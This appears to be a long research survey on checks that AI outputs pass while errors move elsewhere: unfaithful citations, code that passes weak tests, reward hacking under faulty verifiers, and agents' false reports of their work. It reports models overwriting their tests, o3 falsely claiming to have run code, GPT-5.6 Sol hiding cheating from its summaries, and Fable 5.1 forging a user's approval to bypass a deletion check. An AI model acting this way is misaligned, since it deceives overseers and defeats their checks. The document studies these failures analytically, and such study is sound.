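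The review can't show whether the spot checks encouraged this mix of errors, because nobody counted unsupported sentences before the checks began. Filtering and better chatbots could explain the mix even if the checks displaced no errors.

Wiki Education has since changed what it checks. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that when Pangram flags an article, staff remove the text and ask its author to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. The text may return if the author can do so. The quotation is useful here because someone compares it with the claim. The share of student content flagged as AI-written has fallen from its peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%, though some students may just have become better at disguising AI writing.

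### Sources added after the answer

A model can cite a document that supports its claim but did not influence what it wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call such a citation correct but not faithful, because a faithful citation requires both support and influence.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then looks through the documents it has retrieved for something to cite. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory. If it then cites a page that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful. If it cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also incorrect. Some systems post-rationalize by design, writing the answer first and searching for sources afterwards.

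The researchers looked for it in Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that relies on evidence should ignore it.

When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

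Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% applies only to documents with a planted phrase. A page about penguins that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" might also mislead a model that was actually looking for evidence. The experiment does show that Command R+ often chose sources by matching words, but it tested only that model, which is now more than two years old.

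Post-rationalization undermines the main argument for spillover, which is that a model forced to find a real source will use information from it. If the model already has an answer, the source doesn't change it, so a wrong answer gets a working link without being corrected. Requiring a citation for every sentence probably encourages this, because adding a source to a finished sentence takes less work than rewriting the sentence.

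### How often people misrepresent their sources

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility".

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 references in medical texts with the original sources. A "quotation" here is any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. Of these quotations, 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% had a major error, which usually means that the source didn't support the claim at all. One minor error was writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

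The error rate showed no clear trend in texts published between 1984 and 2022. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by the same researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a higher figure of 25.4% because they counted differently. Many papers cite the same reference several times, and the newer review allows for this. The new method gives 17.0% for the studies in the earlier review.

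During those decades, publishers began matching reference lists against databases such as CrossRef. If such checks pushed many errors into unchecked claims, misrepresentation should have risen, but it didn't. This is weak evidence, because the studies varied widely and none compared journals that ran these checks with journals that didn't.

Some of the AI results look less alarming next to the human figures. In *OpenBioRQ*, 10.6% to 15.9% of citations pointed to the wrong paper, which is not far above the 8.0% rate of major errors in published medicine, though the two studies used different questions and different judges. The models had a much higher share of partly supported claims.

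The baseline also helps interpret the Wikipedia review, which had no comparison group of human-written articles. If each reference had an 8% chance of a major error, independently of the others, 57% of articles with ten references would contain at least one. So if a single bad sentence were enough to fail an article, a failure rate of two-thirds would be unremarkable. But articles in which nearly every cited sentence fails are far outside the human range.

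### Whether citations make readers less careful

Unsupported citations do more harm if readers trust them without checking them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested this by showing people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random.

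Only 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42%) checked any of them, though each participant read about ten cited answers. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so random citations increased trust only when participants didn't check them.

Participants who checked more citations also gave lower trust ratings. Checking may have exposed bad sources, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. The researchers assigned the citations at random but let participants choose whether to check them, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

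It also can't show whether citations made people less careful overall, because the group without citations had none to check. No participant saw a notice that a program had verified the links or quotations. Such a notice could make readers check even less, or it could lead them to focus on whether the source supports the claim, which the program hadn't tested.

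## Code that passes its tests

A software test checks more than a quote matcher or a link checker does, because it runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. But it covers only the inputs that somebody chose. This Python function should tell whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

It gives the right answers for 2024, 2023 and 2000, so it would pass tests for those three years. It gives the wrong answer for 1900, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

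A suite that caught this mistake could still leave a lot unchecked. Most tests don't check whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions or duplicates existing code, and most don't check whether it is secure. For example, a function that sends users the files they ask for can pass every test that uses ordinary file names, yet let a stranger download the site's passwords by typing the path to them.

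Code that passes its tests can still misbehave on inputs the tests omit, or lack a quality the tests don't check. Training a model to pass tests could make either problem worse.

### Three tests or a hundred

Common test suites miss many errors. Gupta and Joshi report that models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 29% when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests.

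Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, in two ways on the same 250 Python exercises from the MBPP collection. In one arm, a program earned a reward if it passed the exercise's original tests, usually about three. In the other, it had to pass a different suite of about 105 tests. Both arms used the same prompts, random seeds and number of training steps. The preregistered main analysis tested whether training with the weaker suites lowered the model's score by at least 1.5 percentage points on exercises it hadn't trained on.

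The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training than the model trained on the larger suites. On the new exercises, it scored 0.20 points worse, with an upper limit of 0.75 points on that difference. The larger suites removed the inflation from the training score but added very little ability. If anything, the comparison favoured the larger suites, because Zhang used the same kind of suite to score both models.

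About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the larger suite. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and concluded that 48% were wrong, down from a first estimate of 69% before the audit rules were improved. Most of the others failed for another reason, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the exercise had ruled out.

Training on three tests doesn't seem to have made untested behaviour worse. In both arms, the share of new MBPP exercises on which the model passed the larger suite rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points, so errors on inputs that the original tests omit became less common. This looks like spillover from training on the tests. But some of the improvement may be unrelated to what the tests checked. No arm received a meaningless reward for comparison, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's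 mathematics score by 21 points.

The one hint of harm comes from 47 new exercises whose original tests were weak, where the model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the other. Zhang ran this comparison only after seeing the data, and five exercises accounted for 60% of the gap. A second family of models showed the opposite.

The weak tests may have done so little damage partly because correct and incorrect programs earn the same reward if they pass. Training favoured incorrect programs when every passing program in a group failed the larger suite, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any passes. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite didn't grow over 400 steps. It didn't grow over 800 steps in two other small models either, though for one of them the statistical test could easily have missed a modest rise.

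The untrained models already made the same mistakes. The wrong programs also varied a lot, and on the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 were different. A mistake like the one in the leap-year function earns a reward on only one exercise, so a model can't learn it as a general way to earn rewards.

### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

Some checker faults reward a general habit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building deliberately faulty checkers. A random error, such as reversing one verdict in five by chance, doesn't depend on what the model wrote. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

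The researchers trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, both models went from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors by the checker slowed learning but didn't change the final result much. Systematically rejecting correct answers had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When it rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese. The other model, OLMo, inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language.

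Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to almost nothing when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%. The models that learned to begin with "Certainly" then did the sum properly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote a program they couldn't run and made up its output.

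Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage. For a feature such as a particular phrase, this is the average amount by which answers with the feature score above or below their group when a perfect checker grades them. When a rewarded feature was common at the start, a positive average usually led to a plateau and a negative one to collapse. Rare features with a negative average tended to die out.

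A checker's low initial error rate does little to protect the trained model's accuracy. The researchers halved the range of near misses the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The checker then made fewer mistakes at first, but the trained models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

Tampering with the tests can earn a model reward on every programming exercise. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) let models overwrite the program that tested them. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to do this during training, and their real performance stopped improving. Six more runs started with models trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models were cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

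Gupta and Joshi also describe a run in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of its problems. When they reduced the reward for answers where the model's internal activity resembled cheating, it cheated in 24.9% of attempts and solved 12.0% of problems. This is good evidence that learning to cheat left the model less able to solve problems.

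The starting mix of answers also matters. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors multiply. In their simplest example, a model has three possible answers to a prompt: one is correct, with probability $p_G$, one is wrong but accepted, with probability $p_H$, and one is rejected. Training raises the total probability of acceptance, $p = p_G + p_H$, and the balance between the two accepted answers changes at the rate

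$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

The wrong answer's probability increases relative to the correct one's only if it is already higher, and the pressure disappears as $p$ approaches 1. In a real model, all answers share parameters, so learning to avoid rejected answers can also make accepted errors more or less likely.

Moya and colleagues then simulated training on several prompts at once. When half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correct answers declined steadily. When 30% were wrong, correct answers increased and then declined, and when 10% were wrong, they increased throughout. Zhang's results fit this pattern, since only about 7% of the rewarded programs in the main experiment were really wrong.

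### Visible and hidden tests

A coding agent working on a large program can usually see some of the program's tests and run them as often as it likes. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how well the resulting code does on hidden tests, using 30 tasks that range from programs that read a common data format to operating system kernels. The visible tests cover each feature separately, while the hidden ones combine features as a user would. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and a hidden test can require all three in one query.

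In this benchmark, the reward hacking gap is the visible score minus the hidden score. Agents' visible scores were uniform, but the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Zhang cites work on long programming tasks in which a similar gap widened by 28 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

Ordinary bugs can also cause this gap, so "reward hacking" is too strong a name for it. Features that work separately can fail together, and longer programs have more places for such bugs. Khalifa and colleagues state that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to prove reward hacking. They look for specific signs, such as code that copies values from the visible tests or always returns a fixed answer. The leap-year function shows neither sign, and its author may have forgotten the rule about centuries.

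The gap can't show displacement either, because the hidden score might have been just as low if the agent had never seen a test. A better experiment would give the same agent each specification with and without the visible tests, then compare the hidden scores. If the visible tests help the agent find real bugs, its hidden score should be higher with them.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, also judge qualities that tests don't address. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems from 12 Python projects, with tests to check each solution. These tests don't fully check even the code's behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5% of the tasks it tried, a program searching for loopholes found a solution that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

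METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a review by four maintainers from three of these projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave them 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

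Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR scaled the models' results accordingly. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were still unacceptable. On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these errors. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. A developer could probably fix many of these after one round of comments, but METR gave the models no chance to revise.

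The share of acceptable patches rose over the period, though by about 10 points a year less than test scores did. The evidence for a slower rise is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. For one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. None of this is displacement, because acceptance didn't fall.

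Some changes between particular models look more worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do their job. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would have failed the tests now passed, and their only fault was poor code quality. Across the five models, passing patches rose from 30 to 63 out of 95 tasks. If maintainers had rejected half of them each time, passing but unacceptable patches would have risen from 15 to about 31 while failures fell from 65 to 32, an apparent displacement ratio of 0.5.

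This ratio is misleading for the same reason as a one-label count of the errors in *Leiske*. METR records only the main reason for rejecting each patch, and a failed test outranks everything else, so if a patch fails its tests, any style problem it also has goes unrecorded. When a later model fixes the behaviour but not the style, the style problem is counted for the first time, although it was there before. To measure a real change, maintainers would need to rate the style of failing patches too.

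Newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and much else, so even a clear fall in quality wouldn't show that test rewards had caused it. Code quality then mostly improved from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5, from the same period, was much worse on quality than Anthropic's models, which suggests that developers' other choices matter a lot.

An earlier METR review can't extend the trend. In it, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, and the human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the newer study.

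### Code that works but isn't secure

Security is easier to measure than readability, because researchers can write tests that attack the code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used such tests to build a benchmark called SusVibes. For each task, they took an open-source project as it was before a real security fix and deleted the flawed feature. An agent then had to write the feature from a description that didn't mention security. The 186 tasks have an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests each.

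An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. About four out of five working solutions therefore had a known kind of vulnerability. Current models are much stronger, so these figures may be out of date.

The tasks also come from features that a person had already written insecurely. By design, the original human code passes every functional test but doesn't pass the full security check for any task. The 11.8% therefore isn't evidence that models write less secure code than people do, and it doesn't measure how often models write insecure code on ordinary tasks.

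Zhao and colleagues also tried asking the agent for more secure code, either having it identify the likely weakness itself or naming the weakness in the prompt. Security improved, but the share of solutions that worked fell by about 7 percentage points. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this suggests that security and function are partly substitutes, so rewarding function alone could reduce security. But training may not have the same effect as prompting, and some of the drop could come from badly written security checks that break features.

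Zhao and colleagues measured only finished models, so their results can't show whether security fell, stayed flat or rose more slowly than function. The broader evidence on coding agents has the same gap. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey runs to September 2026, found audits of the checkers used for agents but no studies of the effects of training against them.

### More tests and a second reader

The simplest remedy for behaviour that tests miss is to add tests the model can't see. Ray (2026) tried this on a small scale in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, which recommends attacking a checker with deliberately wrong answers before using it as a reward. One checker in the paper scored simple functions, such as one that reverses a string. At first it accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it counted printed text as a correct result. Requiring the function to return the right value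 cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. But Ray designed both the wrong programs and the tests, so the zero applies only to those programs.

Developers can also find weak test suites with little compute. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each exercise and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. On exercises where at least one solution did this, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training later failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would remove about half of these cases.

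Extra tests introduce errors of their own. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change rather than accept every valid solution. Models also write faulty tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

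Once hidden tests are part of the reward, a model can also learn from their results without seeing the tests. The developer then needs another set of tests, kept out of training, to measure whether behaviour on unrewarded inputs has improved. Adding more functional tests also won't make the code readable.

A second judge, usually another language model, can read code that has already passed its tests. Zhang asked two large models to pick out the wrong programs among those that had passed the original tests, without running any code. On programs by two of the small trained models, GPT-5.6 ranked a correct program above a wrong one about 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

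The judges did much worse on code by stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62% on its own passing programs, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 64% on its own. When the two judged each other's programs, their scores stayed between 59% and 64%. The scores were probably low mainly because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, though Zhang couldn't rule out a small additional effect from models judging their own work. A second judge may therefore help least with strong models' code, which is the code developers most want checked.

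Using the judge as a filter is safer than using it as a reward. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which an easily fooled judge accepted as a correct answer. Requiring the code to pass its tests as well would reject those outputs, but not a wrong program that both the tests and the judge accept.

### Auditing accepted answers at random

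Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't solve the problem just by recording more of what happens in training. Two training runs can use the same tests and get the same verdicts, even though every accepted program is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The records of the two runs are then identical, so no monitor that uses only those records is guaranteed to tell them apart. The monitor needs information about correctness from another source, such as a person who knows that 1900 wasn't a leap year.

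Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that would have reached a plateau, but they needed it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

Moya and colleagues propose a more targeted method called projected audit correction. It adds five steps to ordinary training:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, the checker scores them, and the training program works out its usual update.
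2. Someone audits each accepted answer with a fixed probability $\rho$, such as one in four, and records whether it is really correct.
3. The program uses the audited errors to estimate $\hat h$, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make accepted errors more likely. It gives each audited error a weight of $1/\rho$, so that on average the audited errors stand in for those nobody checked.
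4. It estimates $\hat g$, the direction that would make acceptance more likely, and removes the part of $\hat h$ that points the same way:

$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g \cdot \hat h}{\lVert \hat g \rVert^2}\,\hat g$$

5. It rescales $v$ and subtracts it from the usual update.

Suppose there are only two parameters, with $\hat g = (2, 0)$ and $\hat h = (3, 1)$. Then $v = (3, 1) - 1.5 \times (2, 0) = (0, 1)$. Moving against $\hat h$ would reduce accepted errors, but it would also reduce acceptance and might make correct answers less likely. Moving against $v$ changes only the second parameter, which has no immediate effect on acceptance. If total acceptance stays the same and accepted errors become less likely, correct answers must become more likely by the same amount.

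The guarantee depends on several conditions. The checker must stay the same throughout and accept every correct answer. The audits must cover every accepted error that the model might produce, and the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward. If all of this holds throughout training, the share $q$ of accepted answers that are wrong obeys

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

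where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $\kappa$ is a minimum for its effectiveness and $D$ is the greatest pressure towards accepted errors. The first term shrinks over time. The second is the share of errors that continuing pressure can sustain, and a stronger correction lowers it. The proof also assumes smooth, exact updates, which real training only approximates.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned a reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. The table gives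 average results on new prompts after 20 rounds.

| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary training | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.6% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Projected correction, one in four audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Correction without projection, one in four audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

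Ordinary training shows displacement most clearly. The share of rejected answers fell by 29.9 points, while the share of accepted errors rose by 58.1. If the rejected answers were wrong only in their last two digits, like the examples the model had studied, the displacement ratio was about 1.9. Even if all of them were also wrong in the first ten digits, which were unchecked, the share of answers with errors there would have risen from about 70% to at least 97%. The audited runs started from the same model and used the same number of answers, so the correction accounts for the difference between them and ordinary training.

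The researchers set up the task to make this likely by supplying the shortcut, teaching the model to use it, and starting with more accepted errors than correct answers. The experiment shows how severe displacement can get, but Zhang's programming exercises are closer to ordinary practice.

Most of the benefit came from the audits rather than the projection. With every accepted answer audited, the version with projection was correct on 85.0% of a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the version without it, but the two did about equally well by the end. Auditing one accepted answer in four took an average of 72 audits per run.

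Large training runs produce far more answers than this, and auditing a program takes longer than checking 12 digits. At an audit rate of 1%, each error found would count 100 times, so a few unlucky choices of what to audit could push an update in the wrong direction. The auditor could also mark insecure or unreadable code as wrong, extending the method to qualities that tests don't check, though Moya and colleagues didn't try this.

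Real test suites also break the condition that the checker accepts every correct answer. The larger suites in Zhang's experiment rejected some correct programs, as do the overly strict tests that OpenAI describes. Training then discourages the model from writing such programs, so the number of correct programs can fall even while the audits reduce accepted errors.

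## What coding and research agents say they did

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report. After repairing the leap-year function, an agent might write, "I fixed the rule for century years, ran the full test suite and compared the output with real calendar data." The tests check the code but not this message. If none of them covers 1900, the code can pass even though all three claims are false.

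A program could check part of the message. Agents run commands through software that can keep a log, so a program can search the log for the test command and its result. It could not easily tell whether the agent used real calendar data or made some up.

### The laptop o3 didn't have

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the non-profit research lab Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, o3 said it had timed a program outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro, and copied the numbers into its answer. According to a summary on the developer site SegmentFault, o3 also said the laptop had 32 GB of memory and gave the exact versions of macOS and Python.

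Another user asked for a random prime number. o3 claimed to have generated one with Python and tested it. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

Transluce generated many more conversations automatically and searched them with its analysis tool, Docent. Like o3, the older models o1 and o3-mini falsely claimed to have run code. All three are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and which OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning. They made these false claims more often than OpenAI's GPT-series models of the time, such as GPT-4o. Transluce was looking for this behaviour, so its results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

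Transluce proposed several causes. Some apply to any language model: it may imitate people who time programs on their laptops, or go along with a user who assumes it can run code. Others apply mainly to reasoning models. If training rewards only correct answers, it doesn't reward a model for admitting that it couldn't run the code. Pretending to run code might also help the model work through some training problems. OpenAI also discarded the chain of thought after each reply, so when a user asked how o3 had got a number, that reasoning was no longer available to it.

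Transluce didn't test any of these causes separately. Its comparison favours the ones specific to reasoning models, but those models differ from the GPT series in several ways.

### Broken tools and missing images

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. When training GPT-5's reasoning version, OpenAI gave it some tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, some search tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to an image that OpenAI had removed. OpenAI then compared the new model with o3.

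| Test | Failure counted | o3 | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | Deceptive answer | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive answer | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive answer | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Unanswerable questions | Answering anyway | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The three largest improvements came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The last test measures honesty but also depends on whether a model notices that a question has no answer. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-5 learned to admit particular kinds of failure more than failure in general.

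OpenAI also ran a monitor over the chains of thought behind a large sample of typical conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of examples, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations.

The only category of deception that became more common was leaving out required citations, although in many of these cases GPT-5 had no relevant source to cite. Leaving out a citation is better than citing an irrelevant source, because the reader can see that the citation is missing. OpenAI later found a less open evasion in GPT-5.1, a deceptive behaviour it called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", and it tests for this behaviour in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

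### Rates in 2026

Agents were still making false reports about their work in 2026. Forkast describes an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. Research & Development World reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model, and couldn't produce a usable measurement of Sol's abilities.

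OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, the previous-generation GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to tempt models into dishonesty, so these ratios may not hold in ordinary use.

For a more realistic comparison, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, with simulated tools. It counted minor misbehaviour, which often meant overstating confidence or success. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave both models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data labels.

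Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often, during reinforcement learning, a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. The classifier used to detect these contradictions flagged only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed subtler ones. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card from June, gives rates of dishonest code summaries.

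| What the evaluator counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor misbehaviour in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 13.6% |
| Falsified data labels | GPT-5.6 Sol, 36% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.17% |
| Clear-cut false accounts during training | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 0.18% |
| Dishonest code summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 65.2% | Claude Fable 5, 4.6% |

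All four measures fell, but the rates depend greatly on the choice of tasks and the definition of a false report. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time in one test, but Anthropic's classifier flagged it in only 0.46% of training episodes. The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, so Apollo warns that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence.

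Anthropic's figures contain no evidence that less cheating led to more false reports, since both became rarer. On a large family of coding tasks, earlier Claude models earned a reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes, compared with about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic changed much else between models.

One incident does look like displacement. Anthropic's software required a user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete anything. The model invented a quotation from the user, beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", to satisfy the check, which evidently didn't confirm who had written it. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

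### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its normal answer, the model was instructed to write a confession that listed the instructions and goals the answer should have met, judged whether the answer met each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. Honestly admitting a failure raised the confession's score and did not affect the reward for the answer.

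In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the first three have 11, 19 and 20 words. These labels are a small false report of the model's work and could fool a grader who doesn't count the words. In its confession, the model wrote that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of its failures that it didn't confess depends on how often it failed. That share would be about 9% if the model failed in half of all cases, and 44% if it failed in one case in ten. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion caused by ambiguous instructions or by mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

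A simple calculation shows why a separate reward might help. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for apparent success, nothing for a false claim that it catches, and $r$ points for an admitted failure. If the grader catches a share $q$ of false claims, a model that has failed does better by admitting it only when

$$r > 1 - q$$

If the grader catches 30% of false claims, an admission has to earn more than 0.7 points. OpenAI took roughly this approach with GPT-5, rewarding admissions on tasks that the model couldn't complete. On ordinary tasks, such a high reward for admitting failure would leave little extra reward for success. A separate confession avoids this conflict because the answer can earn the full reward for success while the confession earns its own for honesty.

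OpenAI tested this by using a weak, easily fooled model to judge both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers scored better with the weak judge but worse with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. But a model that always confessed would also score 100%, and its confessions would seem to become more accurate as failures became more common. Ruling out indiscriminate confession would also require knowing how often the model confessed to failures that hadn't happened.

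The honesty judge, too, can check only some claims. It can compare "I ran the tests" with a log, if it has one, but it has no answer key showing whether the model followed every instruction. If the model and the judge both miss a bug, a confession that reports no problems can get the top score. A model could also learn to confess to small faults that the judge can easily confirm while leaving out larger ones. OpenAI argues that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that fools the judge, but it calls the experiment a small proof of concept, and the truth might not remain easier with more training.

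The confession also doesn't correct the original answer, so the method can reveal displaced errors without reducing their number. Someone who reads only the letter will still see the wrong word counts.

### Reward, imitation or lost context

The weak-judge experiment is the best evidence that rewards affect what models report. During training, the same model's answers became less accurate while its confessions became more accurate. Neither imitation of human writing nor missing information easily explains this difference. But the experiment measured whether the model followed instructions, so it doesn't directly explain why o3 claimed to own a laptop.

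The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 also fits the reward explanation, since OpenAI had rewarded admissions of failure and the largest gains came on similar tasks. But OpenAI changed other things between the two models, so this evidence is weaker. The system card suggests that models learn some deception from their original training text and some from reinforcement learning that rewards tricking a fallible grader.

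Imitation of human writing explains the content of false reports better than their frequency. People mention their laptop's memory when they report how fast a program ran, and o3 probably got the idea from them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) compares agents that claim to have completed operations they never performed to people who hide failures from their bosses. But the GPT-series models had also learned from huge amounts of human writing, and they made false claims about running code less often than the reasoning models.

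Lost context could explain some of o3's answers to follow-up questions, but it can't easily explain the results with missing images. o3's input contained the question and no image, and the model still gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time. Forkast also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating out of its summaries while describing it as cheating in its reasoning, so it had the information it needed to report honestly.

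Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI blamed Sol's misconduct on "overeagerness to complete the task" and on reading instructions too permissively. Overeagerness fits the reward explanation but does not establish how the model learned the behaviour.

Lost context may matter more in tasks that last for hours, where software often replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary. If that summary omits a failed test, an agent could report success even with no incentive to mislead. Anthropic lists very long tasks as a blind spot of its automated audit, so the decline in false completion claims that the audit found may not extend to them.

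## Correct final answers and unsound reasoning in mathematics

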